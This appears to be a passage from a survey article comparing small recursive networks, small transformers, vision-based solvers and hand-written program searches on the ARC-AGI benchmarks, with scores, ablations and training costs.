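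The figure of 7 million weights leaves out TRM's table of identifiers. Neri and colleagues count 6,829,058 weights in the network and 448,719,872 numbers in the table, 66 times as many. The system therefore stores far more than 7 million numbers, but the full total exaggerates what a single puzzle requires, because each answer uses only one list of 512 numbers from the table.

Most of the table is probably redundant, since it holds up to about a thousand separate lists for what is essentially one rule. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) instead builds each list from three shared parts, which represent the puzzle, the rotation and the colours. In a similar recurrent network with extra training data, this version needed only 1.5 million numbers and scored 79.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 78.5% for the full table. Simply shortening the lists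 from 512 numbers to 8 lowered the score from 49.8% to 38.3% in shorter training runs.

### Scores in 2025

TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on that of ARC-AGI-2, with two guesses. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared it with the language models of the time:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
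| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 28.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |

These comparisons are out of date. Grok 4 was already ahead of TRM when the paper came out, and by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparisons were also somewhat uneven, because TRM had trained on the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles, while the language models had to solve the puzzles with frozen weights. TRM also does worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones.

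Training TRM also takes a lot of computing power for such a small network. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it for about three days on four H100s, high-end data-centre processors. Neri and colleagues ran the official code on part of one H100, for 50,000 weight updates with 32 examples each. The resulting model got about 60% of the cells right but solved none of the 400 puzzles, with two guesses at each. The full training schedule processes more than 370 times as many examples, with about 778,000 updates of 768 examples each.

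### What the repetition contributes

HRM's developers credited its score to its hierarchy of a fast and a slow network, but two comparisons leave little reason to think that the hierarchy matters. ARC Prize replaced both networks with an ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had the same number of weights. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) later compared one shared network with two separate ones at equal size, and the shared network did better on ARC-AGI-1.

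The rounds of revision had a much larger effect. When ARC Prize trained HRM with two rounds instead of one, its score rose by 13 points, and with eight rounds it was twice as high as with one.

Most of this gain comes from revising during training rather than at test time. ARC Prize also tested an HRM that had trained with up to 16 rounds of revision but was allowed only one round per test puzzle. It still scored over 15 points higher than an HRM trained with a single round, and additional rounds at test time made less difference.

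Roye-Azar and colleagues found a similar pattern within TRM. They read off its answer after each update of the latent state and applied the usual voting. The score was 38.3% after the first update, 40.5% after the fourth, and still 40.5% after the sixth. They don't make clear how many of the 16 outer rounds each measurement included, so this is weaker evidence about the rounds than ARC Prize's experiment. Still, TRM usually seems to find the answer to an ARC puzzle almost at once or not at all, rather than reasoning its way there slowly.

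Extra rounds at test time help more on Sudoku than on ARC-AGI. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a variant of TRM with 16 rounds, then tested it with different numbers of rounds. It solved 85.1% of very hard Sudokus with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave their recursive model extra rounds, it improved considerably on Sudoku but very little on ARC-AGI. This may be because a Sudoku solver can apply known rules repeatedly, while most of the difficulty of an ARC puzzle lies in finding the rule, which these systems do during training.

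Repetition might also help simply because it adds computation. *Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ARC-AGI-1 by comparing a network that used the same 4 layers eight times with one that had 32 different layers. Both need the same amount of computation, but the second has eight times as many weights. With one guess per puzzle, the looped network scored 40.0% and the other 23.75%. This is good evidence that reusing the same weights has a benefit beyond the added computation.

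Nobody has a well-supported explanation for the benefit. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a network with few weights overfits less because it has less room to memorise a small set of examples, but acknowledges having no theory to support this. The evidence for "less is more" comes mainly from Sudoku, where a four-layer network scored 79.5% and a two-layer network scored 87.4%. On ARC, Gao and colleagues got a better result with four looped layers than with two, although the larger network also used twice the computation. Sudoku results are a poor guide to ARC in other ways too. Replacing TRM's attention layers, which let each cell draw on information from any other, raised its Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered its ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%.

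### Other puzzles, augmentation and voting

ARC Prize trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles, to find out how much it learns from other puzzles. Its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that learning across puzzles has limited benefits, that HRM mostly memorises solutions to the evaluation puzzles, and that it is therefore fundamentally similar to CompressARC.

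"Memorises" is misleading, since HRM never trains on the hidden answers and has to apply what it learned to a new input. The experiment also understates how much the network learns across puzzles, because what it learns from one of the 400 evaluation puzzles can still help with the others. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that an HRM trained on one puzzle at a time would score about the same as CompressARC, whose score it gave as 21%. Nobody seems to have run that test on HRM, but Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later ran it on TRM and got 19.6%. If HRM would do about as well, around half of its 41% depends on training on many puzzles together. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different networks, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the benefits of learning across puzzles are limited.

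HRM's score on the semi-private puzzles suggests that it wasn't just tailored to the public set. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, nine points below its public score. ARC Prize considered this drop on the high side of normal, but would have expected a badly overfitted system to score about 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

Augmentation helps both in training and at test time. HRM's developers used 1,000 augmented versions of each puzzle, but ARC Prize found that 300 were enough to get close to the model's best score, and that even 30 came within about 4 points. Training on more versions mattered more than voting on more of them at test time.

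Voting substantially improves TRM's score. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 29.25% when TRM answered each original puzzle once, and 40.0% when it answered 1,000 versions of each puzzle, in different orientations and colours, and submitted a single answer chosen by vote. Voting therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the 40.0%, though 29.25% is still high for such a small network.

### Later versions

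Several groups have improved on TRM since. The table gives their scores on the public evaluation sets with two guesses:

| System | Weights in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM, as published | 14 million | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| URM, smaller rerun by Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 7 million | 53.25% | 7.5% |
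| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own model | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.67% |
| CHARM, with generated puzzles | 14 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

STRM, which Glass and colleagues published in November 2026, makes do with one state instead of a separate answer and latent state. After each use of the network, it updates the state s by

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x),

where a is a fixed rate that differs across the 512 numbers of each cell. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales s before the network reads it.) At a = 1, a number is overwritten every time and serves as working memory. At a = 1/13, the slowest rate that Glass and colleagues used for ARC, it keeps twelve thirteenths of its old value. The output layer reads only the slower half of the numbers, so the answer changes gradually.

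Glass and colleagues trained STRM on the same puzzles as TRM for the same number of epochs. But they changed the training recipe and compared STRM with TRM's published score, so the new recipe may account for part of STRM's 5.4-point lead on ARC-AGI-1. Its half-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 is less than one puzzle out of 120.

The Universal Reasoning Model (URM) also has a single state. It loops four layers eight times per round and adds a small operation that mixes each cell with its neighbour in reading order. Without this operation, its score on ARC-AGI-1 with one guess drops from 53.8% to 45.3%. As with CompressARC's one-cell shifts, a little built-in knowledge about which cells are adjacent helps a good deal.

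Gao and colleagues report that URM scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with one guess. In a rerun by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, it scored 49.75% and only 5.83% with one guess. The rerun also reached 53.25% on ARC-AGI-1, but with two guesses, so that score isn't comparable with the published 53.8%. The rerun doesn't refute the published scores because it used two layers instead of four. The published scores are plausible given the results of a similar network that Zhao and colleagues trained without generated puzzles. It was the same size as the original URM and scored 60.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 15.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with two guesses.

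Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own model also looks better or worse depending on the URM version used for comparison. It clearly beats their smaller URM on both benchmarks but trails the published URM on both, by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-2.

Their most interesting result may come from a control, an ordinary eight-layer transformer without looping. It scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they call it "already competitive". That is fair compared with HRM, which barely beat it with one guess (32.0% to 30.75%), but with two guesses the control was 26 points behind their model. The control also did about 1/48 as much calculation per answer as their model, so the gap doesn't show how much looping helps when both do the same amount. On ARC-AGI-2, the control solved two of the 120 puzzles and their model solved 14.

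CHARM, by Zhao and colleagues, has by far the highest scores of the group. It combines a looped network like URM's with the more compact identifiers and many generated training examples. For ARC-AGI-1, the examples come from Hodel's Re-ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, Zhao and colleagues assembled Re-ARC2, a similar set of programs that produce and check new examples for all 1,000 training puzzles.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much each part contributes. On ARC-AGI-2, their network scored 15.4% with the full table of identifiers and no generated examples. Compact identifiers alone raised this to 18.6%, generated examples alone to 28.2%, and both together to 37.2%. Training for more than twice as long and some other refinements brought it to 46.7%. The generated examples made the largest single contribution. CHARM has no large-scale pretraining, but much of its lead over TRM comes from the knowledge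 built into the example generators rather than from better reasoning from the same few grids.

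## Training one small model on all the puzzles at once

A model can reach about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 without TRM's repeated revision. Mithil Vakde, then a newcomer to machine learning, got 44% with mdlARC, an ordinary transformer with no special looping. It trains from scratch on all the puzzles together, which takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and costs 67 cents. VARC, the image-recognition network that beat CompressARC on single puzzles, reaches 54.5% when it first trains on other puzzles, but most of its training examples come from programs in which a person has written out each puzzle's rule.

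### Grids as sequences

The first version of mdlARC, which Vakde describes in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, has four layers and 28 million weights. It processes a demonstration pair much as a language model processes a sentence. A program writes the pair as one sequence: a start symbol, the input grid row by row with a symbol for each line break, a separator, the output grid in the same form, and an end symbol. The four special symbols and the ten colours make a vocabulary of 14. A pair from the 2 by 2 puzzle in ARC Prize's guide takes about 15 symbols, and a pair of 30 by 30 grids takes more than 1,800.

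The network learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, e),

where tᵢ is the i-th symbol and e is a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. As with the cross-entropy in CompressARC's loss, this is the number of bits it takes to write down the pair with the network's help. In an output of four cells of colour 4, the first 4 might take a full bit and the other three almost nothing, because the network already has the first one to go by.

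To answer a puzzle, the network receives the test input and writes the output one symbol at a time, always choosing the most probable one. It adds each symbol to the sequence before predicting the next. The line breaks and end symbol it writes determine the size of the grid. Like TRM, it answers many rotated and recoloured versions of the test input and uses the two most common grids as its guesses.

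Vakde trains the model from random weights in a single stage, using the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the ConceptARC puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles together. The training data excludes the hidden answers.

### Which puzzle and which cell

Like TRM, mdlARC does not read the demonstration pairs when it answers, so the learned list e, called the puzzle embedding, has to store the rule. TRM has a separate list for every augmented version of a puzzle, but mdlARC uses one list for all versions and adds it to every symbol in the sequence. Vakde argues that separate lists slow training and encourage memorisation, whereas a shared list has to store what the pairs have in common.

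Sharing a list between copies of a puzzle makes some rules ambiguous. If every shape in a puzzle falls to the bottom edge, the shapes in a copy turned by 90 degrees move sideways, but the list is the same, and the input grid may not show which way was originally down. The later version of mdlARC adds a learned list for each of the eight orientations, which should remove this ambiguity, though Vakde reports only a very mild gain. It also stops recolouring any colour that appears only in the output grids, presumably because the network could not work out the new colour from the input.

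The network also needs information about where each cell is. Language models usually number their symbols 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits text but not grids. In a grid 10 cells wide, the cell directly below another comes 11 symbols later, counting the line break. In a grid 20 cells wide, it comes 21 symbols later, so a network with this numbering would have to learn what "below" means separately for each width. The matching cell in the output grid is even further away, roughly 110 symbols later if both grids are 10 by 10.

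Vakde instead gives every symbol a column, a row and a layer as its coordinates. The input grid lies in layer 1 and the output grid in layer 3. The start symbol, the separator and the end symbol take the layers around them. A cell and the one below it are now always one row apart, and matching input and output cells always have the same column and row.

The network receives the coordinates through a standard technique called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. A transformer's attention layers compute a matching score between each symbol and every earlier one, which determines how much information passes from the earlier symbol to the later one. RoPE rotates the numbers used to compute these scores by angles proportional to the symbols' positions. Only the difference between two symbols' angles affects their score, so the score depends on how far apart they are and not on where in the grid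 they lie. What the network learns about neighbouring cells in one corner therefore carries over to the rest of the grid.

### Predicting the inputs too

The first version was also trained to predict the input grids. As far as Vakde knew, CompressARC was the only earlier system that had done this. Vakde got the idea from solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand for three hours. Vakde would form a hypothesis from the demonstrations, then correct it after seeing the test input, and concluded that the test input must contain something to learn from.

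Predicting the input grids as well as the outputs plausibly helps. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs and one test input has three known output grids and four known input grids, so the network learns from seven grids instead of three. To predict an input grid well, it has to learn regularities such as unbroken lines or symmetrical shapes, which the puzzle's rule often involves. Vakde explains the benefit in terms of compression. When two sets of data share information, compressing them together takes fewer bits than compressing each separately.

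But much of an input grid is arbitrary. In the 2 by 2 puzzle, encoding the colour and corner of the coloured cell takes about 5.2 bits however good the network becomes, while encoding the output grid takes almost none once the network has learned the rule. When a network trains on both grids, some of the training goes towards details that nobody can predict.

In the first post, Vakde credited the low cost and high score largely to predicting the inputs, then added a note that this claim was too confident. The later version, presented in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trains on the outputs alone and does slightly better.

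### Where mdlARC's score comes from

The first version of mdlARC scored 27.5% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Training and answering together took about two hours on one A100, a data-centre processor, and cost about $2. The later version scored 44%, nearly the same as TRM's 44.6%, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, where TRM scored 7.8%. TRM took three days on four H100s, or 288 processor-hours, while mdlARC took 1.5 hours on an RTX 5090. CompressARC took 20 minutes per puzzle, or 133 hours for the 400 evaluation puzzles, although on a slower card.

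Vakde attributes most of the improvement from 27.5% to 44% to three changes: newer standard transformer components, eight layers instead of four, and more varied and better shuffled data. The later version can also use ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Because the two benchmarks overlap, mixing them carelessly could put the answers to evaluation puzzles into the training data. Vakde warned about this in the first post, and the later program filters puzzles it takes from the other dataset.

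Vakde also ran the later version with one thing changed at a time:

| Version of mdlARC | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| Also predicts the input grids | about 40% |
| Ordinary numbering instead of three coordinates | 24% |
| No puzzle embedding | 24% |
| Trains on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The three coordinates account for 20 percentage points, nearly half of mdlARC's score. They are a form of built-in human knowledge, because they encode that grids have two dimensions and that an output cell is usually related to the input cell in the same place. Vakde nevertheless calls mdlARC "just a vanilla transformer" and dislikes building human knowledge into solvers, including the augmentation that mdlARC still uses. The coordinates contain much less built-in knowledge than CompressARC's design does, and they would suit many tasks besides ARC.

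TRM fell to 0% when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced its puzzle identifiers after training. Vakde instead trained a version of mdlARC that never had identifiers or a puzzle embedding, and it still scored above zero. That network had probably learned to recognise many puzzles from their input grids. For example, a grid divided into nine boxes by light blue lines is distinctive enough to recognise without a label.

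When mdlARC trains on each puzzle separately, its score falls from 44% to 20%, almost exactly what CompressARC and TRM get under the same restriction. More than half of its score therefore comes from learning across puzzles. This matters because Vakde partly accepts the objection that a solver would normally see new puzzles one at a time and could not study the whole test before answering. The experiment doesn't show how much mdlARC gains from seeing the evaluation puzzles together, because it also removes the training puzzles.

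mdlARC never receives the answers, so others who objected that Vakde was "training on test" were wrong if they meant training on the answers. Vakde, posting as evilmathkid on the discussion site Hacker News, compared the method to bringing a textbook into an exam and learning from scratch there. Like an exam, the Kaggle contest for ARC has a time limit, which is 12 hours on four L4s, modest data-centre processors. Vakde estimates that mdlARC's whole training would fit within that.

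Vakde also thinks that researchers gave recursion too much credit for the results of HRM and TRM. A plain transformer with the same score shows that reaching 44% doesn't require looping, but looping can still help. Gao and colleagues found a large benefit when they compared looped and unlooped networks that did the same amount of computation. mdlARC also involves some repetition, because it runs through its layers again for every symbol it writes. Each pass can build on the cells it has already filled in, which might provide some of the benefit that TRM gets from revising.

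Scores could probably improve without new ideas, since different training runs of mdlARC solved different puzzles and together solved 55%. The model page *arc tiny transformer models* describes another small transformer, with 50 million weights, that scored 47.75% on the same set with test-time training, or 51.5% with the pooled answers of three separately adapted copies. It scored only 9% with frozen weights and a single answer per puzzle. A version with 440 million weights scored 9.25% under those conditions, so the larger network did little for the score before test-time training, although it had trained on about a quarter as many symbols.

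### Puzzles as pictures

People see ARC puzzles as pictures, so *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* treats each one as image-to-image translation, the kind of task where a network turns a sketch into a photograph, for example. Its method, VARC, places the input grid on a larger canvas of fixed size and fills the rest with a background symbol. A border symbol marks the edge of the grid, so the network can show how large its answer is.

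The canvas then goes through a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and uses attention to pass information between them. VARC predicts the entire output canvas at once, whereas mdlARC writes its answer cell by cell. VARC represents the rule with a learned token, a list of numbers that serves the same purpose as mdlARC's puzzle embedding.

VARC's training has two stages. In the first, the network trains on 400,000 example pairs for the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and goes through all of them 100 times. In the second, it meets the evaluation puzzles one at a time:

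1. The program makes 50 augmented versions of the puzzle and keeps the original as well.
2. The network trains on the demonstration pairs of all 51 versions, 100 times each. With three demonstration pairs, that comes to 15,300 presentations.
3. The network answers the test input in its different versions, and a vote selects the two guesses.
4. The program restores the weights from the end of the first stage before the next puzzle.

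In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's runs, test-time training on this scale took 12 to 18 hours on an A100 for all 400 puzzles, or two to three minutes per puzzle.

VARC solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way. It never trains on two evaluation puzzles together, so the objection to mdlARC's joint training doesn't apply. It learns across puzzles only in the first stage.

A follow-up system called Embed-TTT first adapts only the learned token to a new puzzle and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck report that this alone solves a significant share of the puzzles, and that adjusting the weights afterwards brings a moderate further gain. For many puzzles, the network therefore seems to have acquired the necessary operations in the first stage, and test-time training mainly has to find a token that makes the network apply them.

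### Examples from hand-written code

The 400 training puzzles contain only 1,302 demonstration pairs, about three per puzzle. VARC's 400,000 pairs come from Michael Hodel's Re-ARC, which has a generator and a verifier for every training puzzle. The generator is a short program that randomly chooses features such as the size of the grid and the number, colour and position of the shapes, then draws an input grid and its correct output. The verifier is a program that computes the output from the input alone, to check that the generated pair follows the puzzle's rule.

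For the 2 by 2 puzzle, a generator would pick one of nine colours and one of four corners, draw the coloured cell and fill the output with its colour. That allows only 36 different examples. To produce more, the programmer would have to decide what else can change without breaking the rule, such as whether the grid can be larger or the coloured cell can lie in the middle. The programmer can't settle this from the three demonstration pairs, so each decision adds human judgement about the puzzle.

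Augmenting an example by rotating it keeps the same shapes in the same arrangement. A generated example has new shapes in new places, so the network can learn which features of the original examples were incidental to the rule. However, Re-ARC only generates new examples of the rules in the 400 training puzzles, which don't include the rules of the evaluation puzzles.

Generators also differ in how varied their examples are. *TraceViT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Re-ARC with a similar collection called ARC-GEN on the puzzles that both cover. The median number of different output shapes per puzzle was 216 for Re-ARC and 16 for ARC-GEN. A network trained on ARC-GEN's examples might therefore learn a rule for only a few grid sizes.

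Re-ARC seems to account for a good part of VARC's score. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained VARC only on ARC's own pairs, it scored at most 40.0%, even with more test-time training than in the original setting. The 14.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of Re-ARC's effect, because they also changed the augmentation in the first stage. Without Re-ARC, VARC has no clear lead over mdlARC, which scored 44%.

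### Looping and intermediate steps

LoopViT combines VARC's approach with TRM's. It passes the canvas through the same block of layers several times instead of through a stack of different layers, and otherwise follows VARC's training procedure. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck say it performs slightly better than VARC with fewer weights.

LoopViT produces a complete grid after every pass, but its training corrects only the last one. Liu and colleagues extended it by adding targets for the earlier passes. They had GPT-5.5, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrite the puzzle programs as chains of single actions, for example removing one shape and then recolouring another. Running a rewritten program produces all the grids between input and output. They checked automatically that the new programs gave the same results as the originals, and also reviewed them by hand. For ARC-AGI-1, about 271,000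 of Re-ARC's 400,000 pairs received such a chain.

Their network, TraceViT, learns to go through the grids of a chain in order, but may spend several passes on a difficult step. On every pass, it also receives a summary of the demonstration pairs and a list of the objects in the current grid. The intermediate grids helped only together with this extra information.

TraceViT scored 67.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24.3% on ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-2, it trained on nearly 878,000 generated examples for 891 puzzles. The network is small and had no large-scale pretraining of its own, but a pretrained language model broke its training examples down into steps, and people wrote most of the code behind them. Its scores are therefore better evidence that a small network can carry out ARC rules than that it can discover them from a few examples.

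### A 76-million-weight model on ARC-AGI-2

A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, according to a news article about the results, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The article has only one sentence about the model and doesn't name the model's author or describe its design and training data, so it is unclear whether the model used generated puzzles.

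According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the public leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private set during the contest, not the public evaluation set, and the private set decides the prizes. The model therefore solved roughly 43 of 120 puzzles whose answers nobody can download. Contestants can submit several times and see each score, which may inflate leaderboard results slightly, but hardly enough to matter.

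This is probably the best result so far on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a model trained from scratch. It is more than four times TRM's 7.8% and well above the 24.03% that won the 2025 contest on the private set. CHARM's 46.7% is higher, but it comes from the public evaluation set. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built on a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, over 2,000 times as many.

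How remarkable the 35.69% is depends mostly on what data the model was trained on, and that information is missing. While developing CHARM, Zhao and colleagues doubled their network's ARC-AGI-2 score, from 18.6% to 37.2%, by adding generated examples. If the 76-million-weight model also had a large supply of generated puzzles, its score is about what one would expect given the CHARM results. If it learned only from ARC's own thousand or so puzzles, it did nearly twice as well as Zhao and colleagues' network under similar conditions, and its score would be much stronger evidence that a model can learn from little data.

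## Program search with hand-written knowledge and no neural network

A computer can solve some ARC puzzles without training if people first write down the operations that a puzzle's rule might use. It then tries combinations of these operations until one combination turns every demonstration input into the correct output. A solver of this kind won the first ARC competition in 2020 with about 20% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A recent one, AlexNot, solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, more than TRM's 7.8%, and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. These solvers need almost no data because their designers supply the knowledge that a network would have to learn.

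### Searching for a rule

A domain-specific language is a set of operations for one kind of problem. For ARC, the operations might include cropping a grid, mirroring it, recolouring it or keeping only the largest shape. A program is a chain of these operations, each applied to the result of the one before.

*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) gives an example that takes four operations. Coloured lines divide each input grid into quarters, and the top-left quarter contains a shape. A small version could look like this, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

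```
1 0 2 0 0
1 1 2 0 0
2 2 2 2 2
0 0 2 0 0
0 0 2 0 0
```

The following chain produces the output (a slash marks the end of a row):

1. Crop the top-left quarter: 1 0 / 1 1.
2. Give its coloured cells the most common colour of the input grid, not counting black: 2 0 / 2 2.
3. Add a mirror image on the right: 2 0 0 2 / 2 2 2 2.
4. Add a mirror image below: 2 0 0 2 / 2 2 2 2 / 2 2 2 2 / 2 0 0 2.

A brute-force search finds this chain by trying all the shorter ones first. With 100 operations, there are 100 chains of one step, 10,000 of two, a million of three and 100 million of four. A computer that tests 10,000 chains per second would take under two minutes to test the three-step chains, just under three hours for the four-step chains and nearly 12 days for the five-step chains.

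The search would be much faster if it could keep only the most promising grid after each step, but Ferré points out that there is usually no good way to identify it. After step 1, the grid is 2 by 2, which is further from the 4 by 4 output than the original 5 by 5 grid. The search therefore has to complete a chain before evaluating it. It can save some work by storing each intermediate grid only once, since different chains often lead to the same grid. Here, steps 3 and 4 give the same result in either order.

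A chain passes if it reproduces every demonstration output exactly. Another chain that always recolours the shape red in step 2 would pass the demonstration above but fail one with green lines. If the lines are red in all the demonstrations, both chains pass, and the solver needs another way to choose between them. Most solvers prefer the shorter program, for much the same reason that CompressARC looks for a short description, but this doesn't guarantee the right answer. Ferré's solver found programs that fitted all the demonstrations of 69 public evaluation puzzles, and 12 of those programs gave the wrong test output.

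### Brute force on ARC-AGI-1

The 2020 winner, competing as Icecuber, wrote 142 operations by hand in about 10,000 lines of code, according to *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023). The program computed millions of grids per puzzle but limited its chains of operations to four steps. As *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes it, the program applies the operations to pieces of the input grids and builds a graph of the results until it can produce the demonstration outputs. It can also stack several of these pieces to form an output, so a few short chains can replace a much longer one. Ferré thinks this stacking was a key reason for the program's success.

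Such short chains can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles because most need only one or two reasoning steps, as Vahdati and colleagues found. According to Chollet and colleagues, basic brute-force search could have reached 49% on the private set as early as 2020. That figure combines the results of all the entries and is more than twice the winner's score, so different teams' programs evidently solved quite different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues consider the success of brute force a flaw in the benchmark, because it may reward computing power instead of progress towards more general reasoning.

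Five years before CompressARC, Icecuber's program, which learned nothing, could already solve about as many puzzles in the public evaluation set as the small networks that train on a single puzzle. It scored 30.8% when Ferré reran the code, probably with three guesses per test input, as the 2020 rules allowed. CompressARC scored 20% on the same puzzles with two guesses.

Icecuber's result was hard to repeat, however. Most other searches with hand-written operations scored below 10%. Michael Hodel, who later wrote the Re-ARC generators, won a 2022 competition with 6%.

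### Using compression to guide the search

Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, developed a search that can measure its progress before it has a complete program. The first version, described in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021), went from solving 5 of the 400 training puzzles to solving 29 over a year, with 30 seconds per puzzle.

Ferré's programs are pairs of descriptions, one for the input grids and one for the output grids. A description can leave things open, as in "a rectangle of some size and colour, somewhere on a background". The output description can refer to the input, for example by giving a shape the colour of the larger input rectangle. The search begins with two empty descriptions and adds one detail at a time. At each step, it chooses the detail that most reduces

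L(M) + α L(D | M),

which is the total from Rissanen's principle with the two descriptions, M, as the hypothesis and an added factor α. This factor makes each demonstration count several times, because three demonstrations would otherwise be too few to justify a detailed description. Ferré set it to 10 in the 2023 version and later to 100. Liao and Gu's tenfold weight on errors in CompressARC has a similar effect.

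In one puzzle, each input shows a small square inside a larger one, and the output is a grid the size of the larger square with the two colours swapped. Ferré scales the total length so that it starts at 2, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. The total falls to 0.272 once the search has described both grids as shapes on a background, and to 0.101 once it has added a rectangle to each. Finding that the output is the same size as the larger square brings the total to 0.079, and working out the colours and the small square's position brings it to 0.020.

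The finished pair of descriptions takes 169 bits. Each input grid takes about 79 more bits to specify the sizes, colours and positions that vary. The output grids take no extra bits because the descriptions predict them completely.

This search took 12 steps and fully evaluated at most 20 possible details at each, or about 240 candidates in total. Trying every combination of 20 choices over 12 steps would mean testing 4 million billion. The search can test so few because even a half-finished description makes the grids shorter to write down, so progress can be measured at each step. With a half-finished chain of operations, there is usually no evidence that the steps so far are correct.

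The method can still get stuck. Ferré examined 62 training puzzles that the latest version, MADIL, should have been able to solve but didn't. In 21 of them, the search needed a step that would have made the description longer before it could get shorter.

| Solver | Training set, ARC-AGI-1 | Public evaluation set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 | 44.7% | 30.8% | 20.6% |
| Ferré, 2023 version | 24.0% | 5.75% | 2% |
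| Ferré, MADIL | 32.1% | 15.1% | 7.0% |

Icecuber's brute-force program solved 43 of the 59 evaluation puzzles that MADIL got completely right, plus 74 others. Ferré argues that brute force could never find MADIL's correct programs, which had 15 parts on average and up to 46, because it has to stop at three or four steps. That is true of a search through MADIL's own language, but one of Icecuber's operations can replace several MADIL parts, so the same rule can be a much shorter program in Icecuber's language. So far, Icecuber's large stock of operations and heavy computation have solved more puzzles than Ferré's better search.

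### AlexNot

In December 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger published AlexNot, a solver that combines compression with a different kind of search. They wanted to find out what deep learning is missing by seeing how far they could get without it. As Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it, AlexNot has three main parts:

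- **A compression score** adds up a program's errors on the demonstrations and its complexity. A lower total is better, so a simple program with a few errors can compete with a complicated one that has none.
- **An evolutionary search** works with many programs at once. In general, such a search makes altered copies of its best programs, scores them and builds the next round from the winners. Unlike a search that tests all chains in order of length, it can reach a long program by improving a shorter one.
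- **Pattern-matchers** look for features that people notice easily, based on the core knowledge that ARC assumes, and steer the search towards programs that use them. If a matcher recognised that an output was symmetrical, for instance, the search could try mirroring early instead of coming across it by chance.

AlexNot keeps many candidate programs, weighted by plausibility, and people can read each one as code. This makes it easier to see why it gave an answer than with TRM or CompressARC.

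AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, which corresponds to 16 of the 120 puzzles. That is a strong result for a program search, because the benchmark's designers wanted it to resist brute force. Zhao and colleagues' looped network scored a similar 15.4% before they added compact identifiers and generated puzzles. Their full system, CHARM, scored 46.7%.

Case and Danger call their score "on par" with the top three scores in the 2025 competition. ARC Prize lists those as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot is roughly level with third place and well behind first. The comparison favours AlexNot a little, because the top three scores come from the private set, whose puzzles no contestant could study.

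AlexNot's low cost is harder to dispute. It takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, so the whole public evaluation set costs less than half a cent. The 2025 contest entries cost about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much. The contest's hardware can work on many puzzles in parallel, so AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, well within the 12-hour limit.

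### Combining search with a network

Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, which is built on a pretrained language model. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that combining neural and symbolic methods works better than using either alone.

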